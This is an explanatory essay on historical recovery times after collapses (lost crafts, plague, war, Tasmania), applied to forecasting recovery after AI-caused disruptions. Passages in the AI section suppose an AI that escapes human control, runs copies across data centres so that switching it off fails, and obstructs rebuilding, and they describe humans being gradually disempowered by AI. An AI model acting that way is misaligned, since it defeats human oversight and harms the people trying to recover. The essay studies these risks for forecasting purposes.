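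The potter's wheel disappeared from Britain in the early fifth century. Ward-Perkins argues in *A Return to Prehistory?* (2005) that too few customers remained to support specialist potters. He dates the wheel's return to about 700, when potters at Ipswich began producing in quantity. By then southern Britain had regained only the economic complexity it had before the Roman conquest. Perry's *Situation Vacant* (2019) dates the return to the late ninth century, a gap of about 500 years. The dates differ mainly because the Ipswich potters used a slow, hand-turned wheel, while the later potters threw their pots on a fast one.

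The later potters were immigrants from continental Europe who probably arrived with Scandinavian settlers. At first, people used the potter's wheel only where Scandinavians had settled, as Perry notes in *Aceramic Revolution?* (2025). By the late eleventh century, England had about thirty potteries making wheel-thrown wares.

Building in mortared stone also returned to England from abroad. In the 670s the Northumbrian abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons from Gaul to build his monastery. Brickmaking took longer to return. It stopped in the fifth century and resumed in the twelfth, according to *one brick at a time*, published by RICS, the surveyors' professional body. In between, English builders reused Roman bricks, as in the nave of St Albans Abbey.

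Smelting silver ore released lead that the wind carried to the Arctic, leaving a rough yearly record of silver mining. The high Roman levels of lead pollution ended with the Antonine Plague, which began in 165, three centuries before the last western emperor lost power. *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2025) dates the lasting return to those levels to the early second millennium. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) dates it to around 1200.

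McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019), in *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, found an earlier recovery that didn't last. Lead pollution exceeded the Roman level for 45 years, beginning in the eighth century, when miners at Melle in western France supplied the Carolingian mint. It fell sharply after Charlemagne died in 814. A forecaster could therefore date the recovery of silver mining to about six centuries after the plague or about ten, depending on whether the recovery has to last. Lead is also a poor guide to the economy as a whole, because mining depends on finding ore, such as the rich new deposits that miners opened in the Harz Mountains in 968.

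The lands of the Western Roman Empire were never politically reunited. China lost its unity when the Han dynasty fell in 220 and, apart from a few decades under the Jin, did not regain it until 589.

### How Greece regained writing

Palace officials in Mycenaean Greece kept accounts in a script now called Linear B. After the palaces burned around 1200 BC, people on the mainland stopped using the script, and nobody could read it until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. The earliest surviving inscriptions in the Greek alphabet date from the eighth century BC, so the gap in Greek writing lasted about four centuries. Some scholars think the gap was shorter because Greeks adopted the alphabet earlier and wrote on materials that have since rotted.

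When the Greeks began writing again, they borrowed the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon, instead of reviving Linear B. They turned some of the Phoenician letters into vowels. The new alphabet had about two dozen letters, compared with nearly ninety syllable signs in Linear B, and even potters and traders learned it. Writing therefore came back in a better form. Greek speakers on Cyprus may never have lost writing, because they adapted an older local script.

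There are too few cases to say whether a four-century gap in writing is typical. The script of the Indus cities disappeared after about 1900 BC, and the next securely dated writing in India is from the third century BC, about sixteen centuries later. Scholars still can't read the Indus script, and some doubt that it was writing.

### People and wages after the Black Death

Estimates of the share of Europeans who died in the Black Death range from about a third (McConnell and colleagues, 2019) to 60% (Radio Canada International, *What Arctic ice can tell us about plagues, climate and conflict*, 2019). Europe's population took roughly 150 to 200 years to recover. England's took nearly 300, partly because plague kept returning. England's population fell from about 5 million in 1348 to about 2.5 million in the 1370s and did not regain its old size until the early seventeenth century.

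Wages rose while the population was low. Survivors abandoned the poorest land and farmed the best, so each worker produced more, and landlords had to compete for labor. The gain came slowly because prices jumped after the plague and Parliament capped wages in 1351. By the mid-fifteenth century, English building workers could buy about twice as much as before the plague. When the population grew again in the sixteenth century, their real wages fell. In the index by Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins (1956), they did not return to their fifteenth-century peak until the nineteenth century.

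Devereaux contrasts the Black Death with the fall of Rome, after which output per person fell along with the population. The difference is probably that the Black Death killed people in every occupation but left governments, towns and trade routes working, whereas the western empire lost much of its trade and specialized production.

Total output fell after the plague. Lead pollution dropped by half or more across the Arctic ice cores. In a Russian core sensitive to German mining, lead levels did not start rising again for more than a century. Greenland's cores show a shorter decline, probably because mines in England and Wales recovered sooner. In the 1450s, new drainage methods let German miners reopen flooded mines.

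### Germany and Japan after 1945

Recovery was much faster after the Second World War. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that output per person fell by almost two-thirds in Germany between 1944 and 1946, and by about half in Japan between 1941 and 1945. Both countries passed their wartime peaks around 1956. The size of these falls is less certain than the recovery dates because Maddison interpolated some wartime figures.

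Bombing destroyed many German homes and railways but less industry than photographs of the ruins suggest. The historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that West Germany had more industrial equipment in 1945 than in 1936. Millions of Germans expelled from eastern Europe also added to its workforce. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most bombed Japanese cities regained their earlier share of the population within about fifteen years.

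Most economic disasters leave a lasting loss. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) uses data on consumer spending per person in 24 countries since 1890 and identifies 53 disasters, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. In the paper's model, a disaster has an 83.5% chance of continuing into the next year, which gives an average length of 1 / (1 − 0.835), or about six years. Consumption fell by about 30% on average and later recovered roughly half of that loss, leaving a permanent drop of about 15%.

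"Permanent" here means relative to the path consumption would have followed without the disaster. If normal growth is 2% a year, a permanent loss of 15% puts a country about eight years behind its old path (ln(1/0.85) / ln 1.02 = 8.2). The country will still pass its old level of consumption, but it will reach every later level about eight years late. For forecasting how late AI will be, that lag is more useful than the date when output regains its earlier level.

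Outcomes varied widely around the average. France permanently lost about 7% from the Second World War, which was typical of Europe. South Korea lost 48% in what the model treats as a single disaster from 1940 to 1960, a period that included two wars. Large losses were typical of the Asian countries in the data. The United States permanently lost 14% in the Great Depression without any physical destruction.

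The figures probably understate the typical damage. Nakamura and colleagues included only countries with unbroken yearly data since before the First World War, which excludes Russia and China. They also cite a study by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena of 190 countries from 1960 to 2001, which found that countries did not recover lost output after financial crises and recovered only part of it after civil wars.

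### What the fast recoveries had in common

Germany and Japan still had most of their engineers, managers and skilled workers after the Second World War. This was probably their greatest advantage, since skilled people are harder to replace than equipment. Both also received American help and could buy machines, fuel and food from countries that the war had not ruined. The United States bought large quantities of Japanese goods during the Korean War.

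None of these advantages was enough by itself. Russia in the 1990s had an educated workforce, foreign loans and intact neighbors, but it did not regain its 1990 output until about 2007. It had to replace its whole system of planning and ownership, whereas West Germany and Japan already had private firms and experience of markets. South Korea also received large amounts of American aid, but the Korean War began within five years of the end of the Second World War. Britain went without the potter's wheel for centuries after Roman rule ended, although potters in nearby Gaul never stopped using it.

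The British case suggests that recovering a technique takes people who will buy the product as well as people who can teach the skill. Perry argues that a potter moved from Torksey to Newark in the late tenth century because Newark's supply of pottery was limited and he could sell what he made there. When demand was too low to support a specialist, knowledge across the Channel did little to help Britain recover the technique.

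Outside teachers still mattered in nearly every case where a technique returned. Continental potters brought back the wheel, masons from Gaul brought back stone building, and Phoenicians supplied the alphabet. After an epidemic in the 1820s, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland no longer knew how to make kayaks and bows. They relearned these skills around 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived.

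### Tasmania and the number of skilled people

A society may also forget a technique simply because it has too few people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its population was probably only a few thousand. The islanders later stopped making bone tools and catching scaled fish. Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland when Europeans arrived.

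In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by an average of α, but results vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than their teacher. A larger group is more likely to include one of them. With *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Skill declines if the number of learners, *N*, is smaller than exp(α/β − 0.577). A group needs about 620 learners to keep the skill if α is seven times β, and about 4,600 if the technique is harder to copy and α is nine times β. Complicated techniques therefore disappear first when a population shrinks or loses contact with others.

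Critics dispute both the model and the example. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on how risky their food supply is and how often they move, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their way of life. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that such models make unrealistic assumptions, including that learners can identify and copy the best person, and that the archaeological evidence doesn't support them.

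Other evidence supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in the Pacific and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) asked groups of two to sixteen people to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated skill.

Group size probably affects whether people keep a difficult skill, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this, because the islanders may have stopped fishing in favor of better food. Specialized work also depends on the number of people who do it, which is much smaller than the whole population. Britain still had at least hundreds of thousands of people when it lost the potter's wheel, but it had too few working potters and too few buyers to support them. A country could likewise lose a modern industry while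 keeping most of its population.

### Recovery times compared

The size of a loss is a poor guide to how long recovery takes. Germany lost almost two-thirds of its output per person and recovered in twelve years, while Russia lost about 40% and took seventeen. When a society lost a technique completely, the technique took from forty years to many centuries to return, depending on whether people elsewhere still had it and whether anyone had a use for it.

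The table mostly lists things that recovered, which makes recovery look more certain than it was. The western Roman Empire and Linear B never returned. The recovery times are counted from either the earlier peak or the date of the loss, and most are approximate.

| Quantity | Case | Depth of loss | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 154 prehistoric downturns | More than half in 34% of cases | Usually longer than the downturn, which had a median length of 98 years |
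| Population | Gaul, Germany and Italy after 164 | Uncertain, but many regions lost half or more of their settlements | 1,000 to 1,100 years |
| Population | England after 1348 | About half | Nearly 300 years |
| Real wages | England after 1348 | No lasting loss; they doubled by about 1450 | None needed |
| Silver mining, from lead pollution | Europe after 165 | About two-thirds in Greenland ice | About 600 years briefly, 850 to 1,050 lastingly |
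| Output per person | Germany after 1944 | Almost two-thirds | 12 years |
| Output per person | Japan after 1941 | About half | 15 years |
| Output | Russia after 1990 | About 40% | 17 years |
| Consumption per person | 53 disasters in 24 countries | About 30% | Half the loss never reversed, relative to trend |
| Political unity | China after 220 | Complete | 369 years, with a brief return after 60 |
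| Potter's wheel | Britain after about 400 | Complete | 300 years for the slow wheel, almost 500 for the fast one |
| Brickmaking | Britain after about 400 | Complete | About 700 years |
| Writing | Mainland Greece after 1200 BC | Complete | About 400 years, with a new script |
| Kayaks and bows | Polar Inuit after the 1820s | Complete | About 40 years |

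## Recovery after a disruption caused by AI

Most societies that recovered from plague, war or conquest did so after the cause of the damage had stopped, and many got help from people it had not reached. After a disruption caused by AI, the cause might still be active, or it might have reached everyone who could help. The length of recovery would depend on how many people survived, which machines and institutions still worked, and whether anyone still controlled the AI systems involved.

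### What each kind of disruption leaves behind

A cyberattack on infrastructure usually does the least lasting damage, because the people and nearly all the equipment remain. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Technicians drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers around the world, including most of those at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of a critical directory offline. Both recoveries relied on something the attackers couldn't reach, and an AI-run attack on many countries at once might leave fewer such backups. If it destroyed large transformers, manufacturers could need years to replace them.

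A pandemic kills people but leaves buildings, machines and records intact. The Black Death is one parallel, and central Mexico is a more severe one. Smallpox and other European diseases, together with conquest and forced labor, killed perhaps 80% or more of its population in the century after 1519, and the native states never returned. A pandemic made with AI help has an added danger, because someone who has made one pathogen could make another.

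Mass economic dislocation destroys nothing physical. In the 1820s Britain had more than 200,000 cotton handloom weavers, and by the 1850s power looms had taken nearly all their work. British output grew throughout, but the weavers' earnings never recovered. AI could displace a much larger share of workers, which would make unrest more likely.

The closest historical parallels to a nuclear war over AI are the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Luisa Rodriguez was surprised by how quickly the two cities restored services (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). About a third of the people died and about 90% of the buildings burned or collapsed, yet trains ran again on the second day and surviving homes had power within about a month. But the rest of Japan could send crews and supplies, and far less outside help would be available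 after a nuclear war that struck many countries.

A loss of human control over AI has no historical parallel. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system might try to stop people from rebuilding if their recovery interfered with its objective. Foreign conquest comes closest, since a conqueror also stays and resists attempts to recover. But conquerors needed their subjects' labor and taxes, and many lost their empires when another power defeated them. Korea, for example, regained its independence from Japan in 1945 because the Allies won the war. People who had lost control of AI worldwide would have no such ally, so past recovery times don't indicate how long theirs would take.

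| Disruption | What is left | What could hold recovery back |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | People, buildings, most equipment | Destroyed transformers, missing backups |
| Pandemic made with AI help | Buildings, machines, records | Lost skills, a second release |
| Mass economic dislocation | Everything physical | Unrest, lost income |
| War over AI | Whatever lies outside the war zone | Destroyed factories, famine after a nuclear war |
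| Loss of human control | Possibly everything physical | The AI systems themselves |

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that switching off an AI system might not be enough to recover from a loss of control, because copies may be running in several data centers, essential services may depend on them, and people or other machines may already have acted on their output.

### Extinction, permanent collapse and disempowerment

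Some outcomes allow no recovery at all, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three:

- *Extinction* means that no living humans remain. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of this.
- *Irreversible civilizational collapse* means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization.
- *Permanent disempowerment* means that people permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, along with any realistic way to regain it.

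Humans could be disempowered without a disaster. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until nobody could regain control. Population and output might be higher than ever, so a forecaster who tracked only those would see nothing to recover from.

Their accounting separates permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that don't. If *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe, *Q* the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once it has happened, and *g* the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe, then

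P(permanent loss) = p(1 − Q) + g

They give no numbers, so this example is invented. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a mild catastrophe, which would have a 99% chance of avoiding permanent loss, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which would have an 80% chance of avoiding it. Then *p* is 5%, *Q* is about 95%, and the first term is 0.24%. If *g* is 1%, the total is 1.24%, and even perfect recovery plans would remove less than a fifth of it.

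A lower *Q* doesn't always mean more danger. If governments prevented every mild catastrophe in this example, only the severe kind would remain, so *Q* would fall from 95% to 80%, but the total risk would also fall, to 1.2%.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a very long delay in recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. Anyone who claims it is has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

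### Would a society that lost industry regain it?

Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher in the 2021 interview, has written one of the most detailed estimates of how long it would take to rebuild technological civilization. She considered a catastrophe that reduced humanity to hunting and gathering, with no one left alive who remembered industry. Few of the disruptions above would do that much damage. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

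Rodriguez first asks what would happen if history ran again. Farming began independently in several regions within about 5,000 years of one another, after the climate stabilized about 11,700 years ago. She infers that farming mainly required a suitable climate and that survivors could farm again within years.

Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain. It may need a rare combination of conditions, or it may have spread from Britain before anyone else could start independently. Rome and Song China both had growing trade and production, and the Song had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, but neither industrialized. Some scholars think growing demand was enough and both were unlucky. Others think industry also needed abundant resources, or institutions and a culture that encouraged invention. Rodriguez adopts the last view to be conservative.

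She treats industry as arriving at a constant rate once farming exists. If it had a 50% chance of arriving within 10,000 years, the average wait would be

10,000 / −ln(0.5) = 14,400 years

Rodriguez uses 10,000 years, which is slightly too short but close enough given the other uncertainties. If Britain was lucky and the chance was only 10%, the average wait would be 10,000 / −ln(0.9), or about 95,000 years, compared with the 90,000 she uses.

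She then estimates how much faster a second industrialization would be. The table shows her guesses and their product.

| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and artifacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
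| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 to 90 times |

Rodriguez rounds the result to 3 to 90 times faster. Dividing 10,000 years by that result gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative, account for most of the speed-up. The product of the other factors runs from about 0.5 to 9, so a second industrialization could take longer than the first even if the libraries survive. Surviving examples may not be enough either. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly forgot how to make concrete for well over a thousand years while the Pantheon stood in Rome. But she points out that the modern world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out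 of a nuclear war.

Her ranges are also only for the average wait, and the actual wait could be much shorter or longer by chance. If the rate is constant and the average wait is 3,700 years, there is a 5% chance of waiting more than 11,000 years.

### What the odds of recovery leave out

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. For this calculation, she assumes that humanity will industrialize again unless a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, kills everyone first. A 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall puts the yearly risk of natural extinction at no more than about 1 in 870,000. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and a higher yearly risk would have given it less than a 10% chance of surviving that long.

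Multiplying the years of exposure by this rate gives the chance of extinction before recovery:

- 100 years: 100 / 870,000 = 0.01%, so 99.99% recover
- 3,700 years: 3,700 / 870,000 = 0.4%, so 99.6% recover
- 33,000 years: 33,000 / 870,000 = 3.8%, so 96% recover

The last figure is 96% instead of her 97%, apparently because she rounded the slowest speed-up to three, which shortens the wait to 30,000 years.

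The calculation omits every danger that people create. Survivors might inherit nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or a hostile AI system, and they might fight new wars. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a society survives but never industrializes. A forecaster can include these dangers as a yearly chance *h* of an event that ends the prospect of recovery. If *T* is the average wait for industry to return, the chance that it returns before such an event is 1 / (1 + hT). This is the earlier formula for AI and disruption, with 1/*T* as the rate of recovery.

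| Average wait | Natural risk only (1 in 870,000 a year) | With an added hazard of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 91% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 73% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 23% |

Nobody knows the right value for the added hazard, and 0.01% is only an illustration. But that rate is small compared with most of the rates forecasters use for modern disasters, and it is enough to make an otherwise near-certain recovery uncertain if the wait is long.

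When she published the draft, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when writing it. Her biggest concern was that extreme climate change could keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. This would undermine the strongest part of her argument, which relies on a climate like that of the past 11,700 years. She also listed other ways she could be wrong, such as overestimating what survivors could learn from books.

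### Whether depleted coal and oil would block a second industrialization

The first industrial societies used coal and oil that were easy to reach, and people have since burned much of that fuel. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that one reason to stop using fossil fuels soon is to leave some for people rebuilding after a collapse. In a review of the book titled *William MacAskill*, Clover (2022) accepts the case for decarbonizing but thinks many readers would find this reason absurd, or at least too abstract.

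Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. He told 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organization, that survivors would struggle to find much oil, but that plenty of coal remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez points to a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. The coal exists, though survivors without giant excavators could not dig it at that rate. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, so their views are not independent.

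Dartnell also considered whether a society could rebuild without fossil fuels. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* gives his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." Electricity would be the easier part. Survivors could attach simple generators to windmills and waterwheels, or use mirrors to boil water for a steam turbine. Solar panels would come much later because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips.

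Heat is harder, because steel, glass and cement all need very high temperatures. Charcoal can provide them, and Brazil still makes some of its steel this way. After a catastrophe that killed most people, forests would soon grow back over abandoned farms. But wood would become scarcer as the population grew, as it did in Elizabethan England after people cut down the woods near the towns. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales around 1850 with firewood would have required about one and a half times their total land area.

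If the collapse came in the next few decades, depleted fuels would therefore probably slow a second industrialization but not prevent it. The argument for leaving coal in the ground is stronger if a collapse comes centuries from now, or if there are several in a row. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about rebuilding many times. Burning the remaining coal would also worsen the climate problem that worries her most.

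### A simulation of repeated collapse

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis, simulates ten possible futures over a thousand years, running each one 200 times. In the model, technology rises by a fixed amount each year and a stock of resources falls by a fixed amount. Civilization collapses when the stock runs out, or at random with a set yearly probability. It then loses part of its technology and stays dormant for a set number of years, after which a fraction of the original resources returns and growth resumes.

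The main result, the share of time that civilization is active (meaning it has any resources left), ranged from 38% to 100% across the scenarios. The two scenarios that scored 100% had no resource depletion and no random hazard, so civilization could not collapse in them.

The 38% comes from a scenario called "Living with the Land". Civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years and then gets back 10% of the original stock, or 60 units, which last 24 years. In 1,000 years it has one active period of 240 years and six of 24:

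240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38%

If 80% of the resources came back after each collapse, civilization would be active for 700 years. The fraction recovered and the rate of depletion had the largest effects on the results, except in the one scenario that random hazards dominated.

The researchers assumed the recovery values, choosing them to fit each scenario's form of government, and say that they are "not based on empirical observation". Their dormant periods last at most about a century, whereas the western Roman Empire's population took about a thousand years to return to its peak. The ranking of inputs partly reflects the ranges they tested, since they varied depletion 25-fold but never raised the random hazard above 0.5% a year.

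The definition of "active" is a bigger problem for questions about AI, because a civilization counts as active as soon as some resources return, however much technology it has lost. In "Living with the Land", each collapse destroys 80% of technology, so in the later active periods technology peaks at only about a fifth of its starting level. Such a society would be far from able to make computer chips. The model shows how resources and recovery can interact, but it can't be used to predict how often a real civilization would collapse or how soon it would regain advanced technology.

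### Whether AI would help people rebuild

Survivors of an AI-caused disruption might still have AI. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it would need several data-center processors, but smaller models can run on a laptop powered by a small solar panel.

Modern books explain how people do things now, but Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors would need instructions that took them from simple methods to advanced ones, one step at a time. A stored AI model could work out those steps for the tools at hand. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis note in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* that survivors might lose time trying to make sense of a knowledge store. A model that answered questions in plain language could remove much of that delay, though its mistakes would be dangerous to people who couldn't check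 them.

This help would not last indefinitely. If a tenth of the working processors failed each year, the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that existed in 2026 would fall to about 2 million after twenty years and 88,000 after fifty. Even 88,000 could answer a great many questions if the survivors had electricity. Stored data may be lost sooner, since an unpowered drive may fail within years, whereas books and microfilm can last for centuries in a dry place. AI would therefore be most useful in the first generation or two, while some people still remembered how the old systems worked.

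Before a disruption, AI may weaken the skills that survivors would need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the drop. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those with help scored 50% on a later test, and those without it scored 67%.

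Both studies cover short periods and single skills, so they can't show that whole professions are losing their skills. But they suggest that relying on AI can weaken a skill in people who already have it and slow learning in people who don't. This matters most after a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI, because people might then have to work without AI when they are least practiced at it. After a loss of control, survivors also couldn't trust the stored models.

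Chipmaking is the most serious weakness, because most of what chip engineers learn on the job is missing from the text used to train AI models. If those engineers died or scattered, survivors could keep using the old chips for decades without knowing how to make new ones.

### Whether advanced AI would arrive a second time

A rebuilt society would probably reach advanced AI again, unless something permanently prevented it. Rodriguez thinks survivors of a technological disaster are unlikely to reject technology forever, because every group would have to keep rejecting it, and any group that didn't would gain an advantage. She puts the slowdown at 10% at most.

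AI could also arrive faster the second time. Getting from the first transistor, in 1947, to today's AI took almost eighty years. A society with good records would know that the approach worked and which methods had failed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, helped by spies and by knowing that a bomb was possible. If trained models survived, a rebuilt society might only need to make chips that could run them, not train new ones.

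Chips are the main reason to expect a slower recovery. China has spent heavily on its chip industry since 2014 and has many skilled engineers and working examples to study, but it still has no equivalent of ASML's machines. Such a specialized industry also needs a huge market, which depends on population. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez estimated that humanity could recover from a 90% population loss in about 100 years at the record growth rate of the 1960s, 2.2% a year, or in about 240 years at the rate of early farming societies. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because it implies growth of almost 1% a year, while the world's population grew by less than 0.1% a year on average between AD 1 and 1700. At 0.1%, regrowth would take about 2,300 years.

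It is hard to predict whether a rebuilt society would handle AI better. It would know what had gone wrong and might inherit safety methods that the first developers had lacked. A disaster can also create lasting restraint. After poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, governments banned its use in 1925. Armies in Europe had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not easily retaliate, so fear of retaliation may have restrained the armies in Europe as much as memory of the First World War did.

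Memory of the disaster would also fade. After a recovery of fifteen years, many decision-makers would have lived through it, but after three centuries they would know it only from books. A society that restored saved models before rebuilding its courts, regulators and universities might have less control over AI than people have now.

Recovery is worth planning for even if the rebuilt society is no wiser than ours. In an illustrative case, the first arrival of advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well, a 15% chance of causing a collapse that people could recover from and a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss. If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding, and the second arrival also has an 80% chance of going well, the second attempt adds 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 11 percentage points, to the overall chance of success. It adds about 8 points if the second arrival has a 60% chance of going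 well, and about 12 if it has a 90% chance.

### One scenario, step by step

Suppose that in 2030 terrorists use AI to help make a pathogen that kills half of humanity within two years. Recovery here means restoring the world's yearly production of advanced AI chips. The probabilities and times below are judgments, and readers can replace any of them with their own.

1. *Count the survivors.* About 4.3 billion people remain, as many as in the late 1970s, when companies were already making microprocessors. Population alone would not rule out a chip industry.
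2. *Check the food supply.* Rodriguez estimated that after a 50% loss of population, supermarket food and grain stocks would last only a week or two, compared with years after a 99% loss. Farms and ports must keep working from the start, or many more people will die.
3. *Estimate the lost skills.* Assume that chipmaking involves 1,000 specialized tasks, that five people know each one, and that deaths strike at random. The chance that all five die is 0.5⁵, or 3%, so survivors lose about 31 tasks. With ten people per task they would lose about one.
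4. *Time the orderly recovery.* Allow two years for the pandemic, five to relearn lost tasks and repair supply chains, and eight for investment and demand to return. The total is 15 years, similar to Japan's recovery after its wartime losses.
5. *Add the worse cases.* Give a 70% chance to the orderly recovery. Give 25% to a breakdown of states and trade that delays chipmaking for 300 years, about as long as Britain went without any kind of potter's wheel. Give 5% to a complete loss of industry, with a wait of 3,700 years, the slow end of Rodriguez's best guess.
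6. *Combine them.* The median recovery time is 15 years, but the average is 0.7 × 15 + 0.25 × 300 + 0.05 × 3,700 = 270 years. More than two-thirds of the average comes from the case with a 5% chance.
7. *Estimate the chance of no recovery.* With the natural extinction risk and an added hazard of 0.01% a year, the chance of never recovering is 0.15% in the first case, 3% in the second and 27% in the third. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to about 2%.
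8. *Change the most doubtful input.* If the chance of losing industry is 10% instead of 5%, and the chance of an orderly recovery falls to 65%, the median stays at 15 years, but the average rises to about 455 and the chance of no recovery to almost 4%.
9. *Ask whether the cause is still present.* If a tenth of the processors fail each year, a fifth of the old ones will still be working after 15 years, so models like the one that helped make the pathogen will probably still be running. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses one to make another, the chance of a second pandemic during the orderly recovery is 14%. The hazard of 0.01% a year in step 7 is therefore probably too low for the first decades.
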